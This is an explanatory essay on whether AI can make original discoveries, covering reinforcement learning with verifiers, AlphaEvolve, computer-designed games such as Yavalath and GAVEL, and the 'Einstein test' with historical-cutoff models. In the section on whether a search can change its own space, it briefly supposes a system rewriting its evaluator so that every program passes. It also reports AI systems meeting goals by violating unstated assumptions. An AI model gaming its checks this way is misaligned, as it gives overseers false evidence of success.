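AlphaEvolve stores its discoveries in a database and leaves the language model unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning changes the model. In the version for checkable answers, people supply a large set of problems and a verifier that scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training starts with either a base model, which has learned only to predict text, or a model with some further training. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

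One common training method, GRPO, weights each attempt by comparing it with the others on the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

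A language model has to find a correct answer by itself at least once before training can reinforce it. AlphaGo's search could use the value network to evaluate a strange move after a few continuations, without waiting for the end of the game, but a language model usually gets one score at the end of a long answer. If the model gave the decisive idea the same probability that AlphaGo's policy network gave move 37, about 1 in 10,000, the idea would appear in about one of every 1,250 groups of eight attempts.

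### Does this training add abilities?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. The paper compared trained models with their base models using pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@*k* with a large *k* approaches the share it can solve at all.

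In one experiment they took Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and trained it on 2,000 competition-style mathematics problems:

| Problems | One attempt, before and after | 256 attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The training problems | 9.9% → 42.5% | 67.2% → 64.3% |
| 821 others from the same collection | 10.2% → 28.3% | 69.1% → 63.9% |
| MATH500, a separate test | 34.5% → 76.3% | 96.2% → 95.4% |

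The trained model was much more reliable, but given enough attempts, the base model solved slightly more problems. On a 30-question American contest, another trained version solved 19 questions over many attempts, while the base model solved 23, including all 19 of those. On a batch of programming problems, a trained model solved 20 and its starting model solved 23. Only one of the 20 was a problem the starting model had not solved.

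Lucky guesses could explain such a pattern in mathematics, where a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning by hand for the hardest questions the models had solved in a school-level set, and found that the base model had at least one valid argument for 24 of 25. They concluded that the training makes existing lines of reasoning more likely and adds no new ones. Their explanation is that there are far more possible texts than Go moves, so a model has to start from what it learned in its first training, and almost anything it tries outside that earns no reward.

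Other researchers have disputed this. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) mentions findings that longer, carefully controlled training extends a model's range, a position associated with the ProRL method. It also cites studies that reached more favourable conclusions by checking the reasoning as well as the final answer.

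Their experiment addresses the groups in which every attempt fails. They gave each of five small models 256 attempts at each problem to find the limit of what it could solve. They then took 20 problems near that limit, showed the model a teacher's worked solutions, and applied ordinary reinforcement learning, repeating the cycle three times. Across three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5.

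A model's range can grow, and a few dozen worked examples may be enough to start the process. But the missing ideas came from a teacher, so the result is less encouraging for invention than it looks. Yue and colleagues also found that a model's range expanded when it learned from a stronger model's solutions. Neither result shows a model getting beyond its range without help.

The distinction between adding abilities and making existing ones more likely is also less sharp than it appears in this dispute. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 90%, it will succeed about once in eight attempts. The base model could already do every step, but in practice nobody would have seen it complete the proof. Most of the tests in this dispute use problems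 that a small model can solve within a few hundred attempts, so they reveal little about such long chains of steps. The largest model that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and much longer training could have a different effect on much larger models.

### What next-token training makes hard

Both AlphaEvolve and reinforcement learning need a language model that produces varied candidates, since selection is useless if the candidates are all alike. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) investigated whether learning to predict one token at a time is a good way to get this variety. It is hard to tell whether a model trained on the whole web has had an original idea, so they built four tiny tasks in which a computer can check originality exactly.

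Two of the tasks imitate Boden's combinational creativity. The paper illustrates the simpler one with a joke: "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the joke's writer must have had it in mind from the start, because it connects spies with shoes. In the task, the model is trained on triplets of two "siblings" followed by the "parent" they share, and must produce new triplets of the same kind. In the harder version, it must produce three items that are all linked to each other. The other two tasks imitate exploratory creativity. In these, the model must produce jumbled lists of links that form a closed loop or a line when put in order. The score is the share of outputs that are valid, absent from the training data and different from one another.

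Next-token training goes wrong in the sibling task because, during training, the model is given both siblings before it has to predict their parent, so it only needs to learn which parent they share. It isn't trained to choose a parent first and then two of its children. Instead, it has to learn directly which siblings go together, which takes far more data. With 100 parents of 50 children each, there are 5,000 parent-child links but around 250,000 pairs of siblings.

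Models can also be trained to predict several tokens together instead of one at a time. When Nagarajan and colleagues trained Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma model this way, its score on the two combinational tasks rose almost fivefold. Diffusion models, which fill in a whole sequence over several rounds, also scored up to five times as high as a next-token model of similar size. The next-token models failed mostly by repeating their training data. Separately, the researchers put a string of random characters before each training example and a new string before each test. This produced varied outputs even when the model always chose the most likely token. The researchers say they do not understand why this works.

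Nagarajan and colleagues call this inefficient learning, not an impossibility, and expect the gap to shrink with more data. In a more realistic test on summarising news, the larger models gained only slightly in variety. The study did not cover reinforcement learning or models that reason in writing before they answer. Such reasoning could get around the difficulty in the joke, since a model can write down "sneakers" first and then build the question, but they doubt this is efficient when there are very many possible ideas to list. The study also did not examine transformational creativity, so its results concern a fairly modest kind of novelty.

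Two later papers build on these tasks. *Multiple Token Divergence* (2025) changes how the software picks tokens once it has been trained. Steering it towards simpler predictions raised scores on the combinational tasks, while steering it towards more complex ones raised scores on the exploratory tasks. On all four tasks, adding this steering to the usual control over randomness worked better than using that control alone. But choosing the right direction requires knowing which kind of task it is. In *Visual General Intelligence* (2026), Aditi Raghunathan, who worked on the original study, proposes a version for image models in which the system would settle on a layout or mechanism before generating any details.

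### Can the search change its own space?

In Boden's terms, all three methods explore a space that people defined. AlphaGo could not alter the rules of Go, and reinforcement learning cannot alter what the verifier counts as correct. AlphaEvolve can change almost anything within the parts of the code that its users mark for rewriting. In the matrix problem, it rewrote the measure of error that guided the search for a method. This changed the rules relative to the starting program, but it was still exploration relative to the evaluator, which rewarded only fewer multiplications.

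One could also let the system rewrite the evaluator, but then the easiest way to get a high score would be to write a test that every program passes. Someone outside the system would have to judge whether the new test was any good.

Proof checkers leave more room for new concepts. Lean lets its users add definitions and assumptions, and checks only that the conclusions follow. A system working in Lean could in principle drop Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and prove theorems in the geometry that results. The checker would accept the proofs, but it doesn't measure whether the new geometry is worth studying. AlphaEvolve can ask a language model to grade qualities that are hard to program, such as simplicity. A user could try the same with depth or interest, but the search would be limited by how well the model judges them.

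AI systems sometimes break assumptions without being asked to. Kohli reports that scientists who use AI to generate hypotheses now have to specify their problems extremely precisely, because the systems otherwise tend to find solutions that violate unstated assumptions. The scientists consider this a nuisance, and they are probably usually right. But non-Euclidean geometry also began by dropping an assumption, Euclid's parallel postulate, and a verifier built on that postulate would have marked the new geometry wrong.

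## Has an AI invented a good game?

A system could search for new games much as AlphaEvolve searches for programs if it could score them, but scoring is the hard part. *Towards generating arcade game rules with VGDL* notes that engineers can test an aircraft wing in a wind tunnel, but no comparable test exists for a game.

Game designers usually want short rules, depth, balance and drama. A deep game rewards years of practice, a balanced one gives neither player much of an advantage at the start, and a dramatic one lets a player who has fallen behind still win. Above all, designers want people to keep playing. Cameron Browne, a game designer and computer scientist, told The Engineer for its article *Good game* that a high-quality game is one people want to play again and again, and that it normally takes years to find out whether they do.

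A computer can estimate some of these qualities by playing a game against itself many times and recording how often the first player wins, how often nobody wins, and how long a game lasts. For drama, it can estimate each side's chances after every move and count how often the eventual winner had been losing. Depth is harder to measure. One measure is how often a program that looks ahead beats one that moves at random, but noughts and crosses would score well on that despite being a shallow game. A more demanding measure is how many levels of skill a game has, where players at each level reliably beat those at the level below, but finding the highest levels takes a very strong program.

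All these numbers depend on who is playing, since a game can look balanced between two weak programs and still be a forced win for one player. Simulated play also can't show whether people will enjoy a game or come back to it. A program can only look for measurements that correlate with what people like.

### Ludi and Yavalath

Browne took that approach in Ludi, a program he wrote for his doctorate. It began with 79 existing games and stored the rules of each as a tree, with branches for such things as the board, the moves and the ways to win. Ludi could move a branch from one game into another or change a detail within a branch, such as how many pieces make a winning line. It then played the resulting game against itself.

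To decide how Ludi should score games, Browne defined 57 measures of a game and asked people to choose the better game from pairs of the original 79. He kept the measures that best predicted their choices, according to Nathan's (2018) summary of Browne's thesis, *Automatic generation and evaluation of recombination games*. Ludi therefore scored its games automatically, using standards that came from human players.

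*Evolutionary Game Design* (Browne, 2012) reports that Ludi produced 1,389 new games with valid rules, of which only 19, or about 1.4%, were playable. Ludi and the human testers both ranked a game called Ndengrod first. The testers' second favourite was Yavalath, which became much better known.

In Yavalath, two players take turns placing pieces on a hexagonal board with five cells along each side. Four in a row wins, but three in a row loses unless the same move also makes four. A player can threaten to make four without making three by placing two pieces on one side of a gap and one on the other. The opponent has to fill the gap, even if that completes a losing line of three. Much of the skill is in forcing a series of these replies while checking that none of them forces a bad move in return.

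The Spanish company Nestorgames published Yavalath in 2009 and advertised it as a computer's invention. By August 2011, users of the website BoardGameGeek ranked it 99th of 4,365 abstract games, ahead of backgammon and draughts. In his chapter *Yavalath* (2011), Browne warns that this doesn't mean it was nearly as popular as those games, only that people who had tried it rated it highly. Comparing it with games of the same age seems fairer. Browne reports that people invented more than 200 other abstract strategy games in 2007, and that only seven from that year were rated higher. He was making the case for a prize at the time, and the game's origin may have attracted some voters, but this is still a good result for a new game.

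It is harder to say how original Yavalath was. Its rules combine familiar parts, and the designer Dieter Stein said he had worked on a similar idea but had not found rules that made it work, which Ludi did. Other designers then extended the idea. In Cross, for example, a player wins by connecting three sides of the board but loses by connecting two opposite sides first. Browne describes these games as a new sub-genre, which sounds like a small change to a conceptual space in Boden's sense. But Ludi produced only the rule about lines, and it was people who recognised that the same principle could apply to connections and groups.

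Yavalath also has a flaw that Ludi missed. In 2011, its publisher, Nestor Romeral Andrés, noticed that the first player can always win by forming a small triangle near the centre. Finding this by exhaustive search would have meant looking 13 moves ahead, through more than 10¹⁸ possibilities, which was far beyond Ludi. People fixed the problem by adding a swap rule, which lets the second player take over the first player's opening move. Ludi's filter would have rejected the game as unfair if it had detected the flaw, so a stronger version of Ludi might have discarded its most successful game.

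### A language model as the source of new rules

In *Brief interview with Dr Cameron Browne* (Nathan, 2018), Browne said Ludi was "depressingly limited" in the games it could express and play competently. Its successor, Ludii, has a language that can describe more than 1,000 board games from around the world. *GAVEL* (Todd, Piette and colleagues, 2024) used that language, combining evolutionary search with a language model.

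The researchers trained CodeLlama, a model for writing computer code, on 574 games by deleting one part of a game's description at a time and having the model fill the gap. The search started from 14 other games. At each step, the system deleted parts of some of the games it had so far, and the model wrote replacements. The researchers had kept the 14 starting games out of the training data, so the model couldn't restore them from memory.

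Like AlphaEvolve, GAVEL kept candidates of different kinds. It used 510 features of each game, such as whether the two sides have different rules, to place the game on a 40-by-40 grid. It compared a new game only with the one already in its cell, so it could keep a mediocre game of an unusual kind even if other cells held better ones.

The scoring started with cheap tests. The system rejected games that wouldn't run, then games in which random players rarely had a choice or one side won far too often. In the games that passed, programs that looked ahead played each other ten times, with a quarter of a second for each move. The system measured:

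- how evenly the wins were shared;
- how many games had a winner;
- how many reached an end within the move limit;
- how often players had a choice of moves;
- how much of the board they used;
- how often a program that looked ahead beat a random player.

It combined these six scores with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. A game with five perfect scores and one of 0.1 gets 6 / (5 + 10) = 0.4, whereas its ordinary average would be 0.85. This suits games, because having plenty of options on the board doesn't compensate for one player always winning.

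Each run generated 4,500 candidates. On average, games that passed the minimum tests filled about 118 cells of the grid, about 27 of which had no existing Ludii game. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, for variations without using the evolutionary search. It filled about 85 cells, 17 of them new. With only three runs of each method, the difference in new cells could be due to chance.

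Experts who knew the Ludii collection then tried some of the high-scoring games. YavaGo stood out. It is a descendant of Yavalath in which five in a row wins, four loses, and players can capture pieces by surrounding them as in Go. Another game changed Havannah, in which players connect sides of the board or form loops, by adding a restriction on placing pieces from a game called Tabu Y. The experts found these games interesting, but nobody has shown that people will play them for years. Todd and colleagues say their measures are far from sufficient evidence that a game is interesting. The model also sometimes added equipment, such as dice, that a game's rules never used.

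GAVEL covers a much wider range of games than Ludi, but its best examples still combine existing rules. Even surround capture on a hexagonal grid had already appeared in a computer-made game, Ludi's Ndengrod. The stronger case for GAVEL is that it can find combinations that work, although its game description language also allows a great many that don't.

### Testing new kinds of chess

AlphaZero is a much stronger player for testing rules, but it doesn't propose them. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) studied nine changes to chess that people had already suggested. Its coauthors included Hassabis and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who helped assess the style of play.

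The researchers trained AlphaZero from scratch on each version. It then played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move. They calculated White's average score by counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, so 50% means that moving first gives no advantage. They also used AlphaZero's move probabilities to estimate how many different openings were worth considering over the first ten moves by each side:

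| Rules | White's score at one minute per move | Plausible openings |
|---|---|---|
| Classical chess | 50.8% | 2.6 × 10¹² |
| No castling | 51.3% | 1.0 × 10¹² |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 51.1% | 4.0 × 10¹² |
| Pawns can always move two squares | 54.0% | 1.3 × 10¹² |
| Pawns can move only one square | 50.3% | 8.2 × 10¹⁶ |

The three middle versions produced fewer draws than classical chess but gave White a larger advantage. Limiting pawns to one square per move made the game fairer, with far more openings, but also led to more draws. AlphaZero can measure these trade-offs, but players have to decide which they prefer.

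When people played the first tournament of chess without castling, in Chennai in January 2020, 89% of games had a winner. That fits AlphaZero's results, but it is weak evidence because wins are also common in ordinary chess below the top level.

Tomašev and colleagues say AlphaZero can simulate decades of human play within a day. That would help a system like Ludi, whose own players were too weak to find the winning opening in Yavalath. But AlphaZero has to learn each new game before testing it, so it is better suited to checking a few promising games than to sorting through thousands.

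### Can a language model tell whether a game is fun?

A language model can give an opinion on a game after reading its rules, without any training on that game. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared such opinions with people's on 121 two-player games, mostly new variants of noughts and crosses. About 20 people estimated how fair each game was before playing it, and about 20 others estimated how much fun it would be.

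For 78 of the games, the researchers could estimate the result of perfect play. They used *R*² to measure how closely judgements by people and models tracked that result, with 1 meaning they varied exactly in line with it and 0 meaning there was no linear relationship. People scored 0.62. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 0.31 when it answered directly, and GPT-5, which reasons before answering, scored 0.82. But GPT-5's judgements of fairness were less like people's than those of o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. Models can therefore get better at judging what perfect players would experience while getting worse at judging how a game looks to beginners.

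When judging how fun games are, the models that reasoned first matched people's judgments better than those that answered directly, but more advanced models weren't consistently better. Fun is vaguer than fairness and seems to call for more thought, but the models generally wrote much less reasoning about it.

People's expectations before playing aren't a perfect standard for judging games either. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) had participants rate games again after playing one round. Their new ratings depended more on a game's length, and generally less on its balance and how much it rewarded thinking. Many people enjoyed games they had lost. A model that perfectly predicted people's expectations could therefore still choose games they would soon abandon.

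Human inventors may not be reliable judges of their own games. In *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process* (2025), people generally expected the games they had invented to be fun, but their ratings barely correlated with the predictions of a program that imitates a beginner's play. The inventors may have been too optimistic, or the program may have missed what they saw in their games. Other people would have to play the games to find out which.

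None of these studies had a 2026 frontier model invent games for people to play or reported a widely played game from such a model. The newest model that Collins and colleagues tested was GPT-5, and the evidence on inventing games is older. Current models might do considerably better, but Yavalath, from 2007, is still the strongest example here of a computer-made game that people chose to play.

### How soon could anyone tell?

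Go earned its reputation over centuries, as generations of players kept finding more in it. Nobody could have predicted this by reading the rules when the game was new. If Hassabis's demand for a game as elegant as Go means a game with Go's record, no new game can meet it soon, whether a person or an AI invents it. Reputation also depends on teachers, clubs and luck, so an equally good game could disappear.

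Elegance is easier to check, at least if it means that a few short rules produce deep strategy. Researchers could train a program like AlphaZero on the new game and see whether it keeps learning to beat its earlier versions, and whether the game stays balanced as the program improves. A program that strong would probably have found Yavalath's winning opening before the game was published.

People would still have to play the game. A fair trial would mix the system's games with new ones by experienced human designers and record which ones players were still choosing six months later. It would conceal who made each game, because a game's origin can attract interest unrelated to its quality. Researchers could also watch whether designers borrow from the system's games, as they did from Yavalath. Six months of enthusiasm wouldn't prove that a game could last for centuries, but a game that everyone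 had dropped by then would be unlikely to.

Such a trial would measure only quality, so researchers would also have to check how much the game differed from those the system started with. YavaGo, for example, is Yavalath with longer lines and a capture rule from Go, even if it turns out to be excellent.

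## Could an AI rediscover relativity from earlier knowledge?

In the Einstein test, researchers give an AI system only the knowledge that preceded a great discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. Physicists settled the value of Einstein's theories of relativity long ago, so researchers don't need years to judge their importance, as they would with the quality of a new game.

Attempts so far have produced a few suggestive fragments but no theory. It is also hard to find a suitable model, because those that have never read about relativity are too weak to answer school science questions reliably, and all those that might be strong enough to rediscover it have read about it.

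### The protocol

Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, proposed the idea as a practical test for superintelligence. In May 2026, with two more colleagues, they published a fuller version, which works like this:

1. The developers submit the system's design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough that the system has not seen. It collects everything known before the breakthrough and removes anything later. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test, but it gets no other outside knowledge.
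3. The testers tell the system which unsolved problems faced the scientists of the time. They try not to point out clues that only turned out to matter in hindsight.
4. A team of experts acts as the system's research assistant. If the system asks for the result of an experiment, the team supplies it, provided that scientists of the period could have done the experiment.
5. The run ends when the system says it has finished, gives a wrong answer that it claims is right, or gives up. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

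The proposal doesn't specify a time limit or how many breakthroughs a system would have to reproduce. A system that passed could then try an unsolved problem using all of today's knowledge.

Hassabis's test is much simpler, consisting of little more than a cutoff date, 1911, and a target, general relativity. He proposed it at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Zhang (张, 2026) in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), from the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes another version, in which the knowledge stops in 1901 and the target is special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905.

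The date matters a great deal because Einstein reached general relativity in stages, and published some of them along the way.

### From 1907 to 1915

Special relativity starts from two principles: the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a steady speed, and so is the speed of light. It follows that people moving relative to each other disagree about lengths, durations and which events happen at the same time. The theory didn't cover gravity, and it conflicted with Newton's account, in which gravity acts instantly across any distance.

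In 1907, while working at the patent office in Bern, Einstein realised that a person in free fall would not feel their own weight. Conversely, someone in a closed lift accelerating through empty space feels the floor push against their feet, just as they would in a lift standing on the Earth. Einstein proposed that no experiment inside a small lift could distinguish the two situations. This proposal is now called the equivalence principle.

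Einstein could use the equivalence principle to make predictions about gravity before he had a theory of it. If a lift of height *h* accelerates upwards at a rate *g*, light from a lamp on its ceiling takes about *h*/*c* to reach the floor, where *c* is the speed of light. In that time the floor gains a speed of *gh*/*c* towards the light, so the light arrives with a frequency higher by a fraction *gh*/*c*². By the equivalence principle, the same must happen in a lift standing on the Earth, so a clock near the ceiling runs slightly faster than one on the floor. A ray that crosses the accelerating lift from side to side also follows a curved path relative to the lift, so gravity must bend light.

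In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun would bend starlight passing just beside it by about 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). He asked astronomers to check this during an eclipse. A German expedition travelled to Russia for the eclipse of 1914, but the First World War began before it took place, and the Russians interned several of the expedition's members.

By 1912 Einstein suspected that gravity was a matter of geometry, and he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann for help with the mathematics. In 1913 they published a theory that described gravity with ten quantities at each point of space and time, where Newton had needed one. Its framework was right, but it had the wrong equations. Mercury's closest point to the Sun moves round by 43 arcseconds a century more than the pull of the other planets can explain. When Einstein and another friend, Michele Besso, used the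 equations to calculate this excess, they got 18 arcseconds. Einstein still kept the theory for another two years, and even argued that equations of the kind he later adopted were impossible.

He abandoned it in the autumn of 1915 and presented four papers in four weeks that November. In the final theory, matter and energy curve space and time, and a falling body follows the straightest available path through them. For a planet whose orbit has an average radius *a* and an eccentricity *e* (a measure of how stretched the orbit is), the closest point moves forward on each trip round the Sun by an angle of

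6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²))

where *G* is Newton's gravitational constant and *M* is the Sun's mass. For Mercury this comes to about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit. Mercury goes round 415 times in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds. As Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out, Einstein didn't adjust anything to make the number fit. The theory also doubled the bending of starlight to about 1.75 arcseconds, and observers of the 1919 eclipse found results close to that.

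Einstein might have failed the Einstein test, because the protocol ends a run when the system gives a wrong answer and claims it is right, and he was defending a wrong theory in 1913 and 1914. But under the protocol he could also have got important evidence sooner than he did. Astronomers in 1911 had the equipment to photograph stars beside an eclipsed Sun, so the assistants would presumably have to supply the result if the system asked for it. Einstein would then have learned straight away that his 1911 figure for how much the Sun bends starlight was only half the true one.

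### What the old books contain

| Ingredient | First published |
|---|---|
| Bernhard Riemann's geometry of curved spaces | 1868 |
| Mercury's unexplained 43 arcseconds | 1882 |
| Michelson and Morley's failed search for the ether | 1887 |
| A full calculus for curved spaces | 1900 |
| Special relativity | 1905 |
| The equivalence principle | 1907 |
| Space and time as a single four-dimensional whole | 1908 |
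| Half the correct bending of starlight | 1911 |
| Gravity described by the geometry of space and time | 1913 |
| The correct equations | 1915 |

A library that stopped in 1911 would hold most of this. It would also hold Einstein's own explanation that special relativity needed extending to gravity and that the equivalence principle was the way to start. The system would still have to see that gravity is geometric, recognise that Riemann's mathematics was the right tool, and find the equations. That would be an extraordinary achievement, but the system would be finishing someone else's theory. A cutoff in 1906 would be a harder test because the system would also have to come up with the idea that a falling man does not feel his own weight.

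The starlight calculation can also help check whether a model has found the full theory, which gives 1.75 arcseconds, or has only learned from Einstein's 1911 paper, which gives 0.83.

The 1901 version leaves more to discover. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried in 1887 to detect the Earth's motion through it and could not. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz tried to save the ether theory by proposing that objects moving through the ether shrink in the direction of travel by just enough to hide the effect. To reach special relativity from there, a system would have to abandon both the ether and the assumption that time is the same for everyone.

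Huxiu's article argues that no current AI could rediscover relativity, even with every physics text from before 1901, because it would judge plausibility by the assumptions in those texts. The argument is reasonable, but it overstates how much the texts agreed. In 1898, for example, the mathematician Henri Poincaré published an essay questioning whether it meant anything to call two distant events simultaneous. A model trained on the period's writing could learn such doubts along with the assumptions.

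### The attempts

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, has come closest to running the test. His project, Machina Mirabilis, uses a historical-cutoff model, a language model trained only on text published before a chosen year. The model, GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Hla trained it on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, then trained it further on physics writing of the period.

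He also used reinforcement learning to teach it to deal with contradictions. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model receives evidence that its physics can't explain and has to reason about why nineteenth-century theory fails. One example is the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light knocks out more electrons but doesn't make them come out faster, whereas bluer light does. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light comes in packets, each with an energy proportional to its frequency.

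Zhang, summarising a feature in *Nature*, reports that when Hla described the photoelectric effect, the model once answered that light breaks up into a great many independent pulses. Hla also gave it the thought experiment about the lift. The model occasionally produced something interesting but mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics books without understanding how the phenomena were related.

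The remark about pulses is less impressive than it looks, because it does not connect a pulse's energy to the light's frequency, and that connection explains why colour matters. The remark may also not have been new to the model. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes explained the newly discovered X-rays as a succession of independent pulses in the ether, and the model could have learned the phrase from writing about his explanation.

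Talkie is a much larger model of the same kind, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. That text runs too late to test whether the model could rediscover relativity. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) suggest later targets, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, a 1935 helicopter patent and the 1942 patent for the process behind photocopiers. They mention Hassabis's question about 1911 but report no attempt at any of these discoveries.

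Levine and colleagues tested whether Talkie could write computer programs, although nobody had built a digital computer by 1930. They showed it some short Python programs and gave it 100 tries at each new problem. It solved only problems that needed one simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, the example program encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the program and changed a plus sign to a minus. They think this suggests that Talkie understands inverse functions. It may, but luck is hard to rule out when it had 100 tries and needed to change only one character.

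TypewriterLM, from June 2026, has the most suitable training cutoff for testing general relativity, 1913. It has 7.2 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) names the Einstein test as one use for such models, but its experiments covered only general language ability and knowledge of historical events. Hla has also released *GPT-1905*, a variant trained on about 40 billion tokens, with knowledge of Lorentz's work but not Einstein's.

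### What a small model's failure shows

Luo and colleagues gave several of these models multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren. They included Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, for comparison. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%:

| Model | Parameters | Text ends | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
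| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

GPT-1900 did no better than chance on the harder questions. A model that weak at science would be expected to fail at discovering relativity, so Hla's result is only weak evidence about whether language models in general could do it.

The scores somewhat understate the historical models' ability because the questions use modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote part of a different test, on common sense, in the style of an earlier century, GPT-1900's score rose from 32.3% to 36.0%. The score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0% but was still much higher.

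*Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that Talkie did poorly even on what should be its strongest subject. Its chat version scored 22.6 on knowledge of the past, compared with 98.2 for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. But when the researchers compared the probabilities that models assigned to possible answers, rather than the answers they wrote, Talkie's base version came first in every category. So Talkie seems to have learned well what a writer of the period would say, but to be unable to make much use of it.

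Hla's experiment rules out the optimistic idea that relativity was so nearly present in the old texts that any model trained on them would produce it. It also gives later attempts a baseline. If a much larger model trained on historical texts fails in the same way, that result will be more informative.

A success would be far more informative than a failure, even from a small model. If GPT-1900 had produced the equations of general relativity, the only serious question would have been whether its training data contained them.

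### Too little text

The obvious next step is a bigger model, but the supply of old text is limited. Alibaba says it trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, nearly 140 times as many as Talkie received. The extra data is probably why Qwen3-4B does so much better despite being less than a third of Talkie's size. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022, but an earlier cutoff would leave less text.

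The text also contains errors, because software has to transcribe it from scanned pages with old type, stains and narrow columns. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on the raw software transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on copies that people had typed out. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. More accurate transcription software exists, but it uses modern language models, which sometimes insert modern facts into the text.

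General relativity poses a further difficulty because its sources are not in English. Einstein's papers of 1905, 1907 and 1911 and Riemann's lecture on geometry are in German, and the calculus for curved spaces appeared in French. TypewriterLM's corpus contains only English sources. Nearly 98% of it comes from books in Harvard's libraries, and Royal Society scientific papers account for 0.13%. A model with a 1913 cutoff was therefore trained on a great deal that Einstein never saw, but its corpus may lack most of what he relied on. Translating the missing papers would help if the translator avoided later terminology.

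Developers could also try to improve a historical model's reasoning without more old text, for example by training it on arithmetic, logic puzzles or formal proofs that a program can check. These exercises wouldn't reveal anything about gravity, but developers would still have to be careful, because a modern library of checked proofs may contain the geometry of curved spaces in a much tidier form than was available in 1911.

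### Leaks

A historical model is useful for this test only if its training data contains nothing from later years, and so far leaks have been hard to prevent. Talkie's answers, for example, name Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936 and include some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Later text can get in through the new introductions and footnotes in modern editions of old books, or through library catalogues that give the wrong date.

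Luo and colleagues found that information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 had leaked into TypewriterLM. They traced both leaks to catalogue dates. The date given for a journal or other series can be the year the series began, so later volumes got through the filter. This is especially a problem for a test on physics, because the leading physics journals had been running for decades when Einstein published in them.

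Low measured leak rates don't rule out that a model has seen later work on relativity. When Luo and colleagues asked their models about events after the cutoff, at most 0.9% of the answers showed real knowledge of the event, even by the more lenient of two standards. But by the same standard, TypewriterLM recalled at most about 20% of the events it was supposed to know, and a model can contain leaked text without being able to repeat it on request. Even a single popular book on relativity from the 1920s could ruin the experiment while barely changing the average leak rate.

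Hla's models illustrate how hard it is to be sure that training data contains nothing from after the cutoff. In the card for the version trained on contradictions, Hla describes its base as 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. In another card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, he says that the standard 22-billion-token base includes some later data, so he built a separate, cleaner version.

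Later knowledge can also enter a model after its main training. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions by training on answers written by a modern language model. The Talkie team used Anthropic's Claude to grade Talkie's replies on how well they followed instructions, but a grader that knows modern physics could easily reward an answer because it sounds right to a modern reader.

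### Hints and hindsight

Even with a perfectly clean model, the wording of the question can give away much of the answer. The fuller protocol warns about this, but its own example for special relativity has the problem, because it asks the model to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Time dilation was a consequence of Einstein's theory, and nobody measured it until decades later. A physicist in 1904 wouldn't have listed it as an unsolved problem, and asking a system to explain it would reveal that the solution involves time.

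Hla's prompts have a similar weakness. Asking why the old physics fails reveals that it does fail, which Einstein had to decide for himself. The lift thought experiment reveals even more, because choosing to think about falling and accelerating observers was Einstein's main insight of 1907. In a stricter version, the model would get a long list of the period's puzzles, most of them unrelated to relativity, and have to choose which ones deserved attention.

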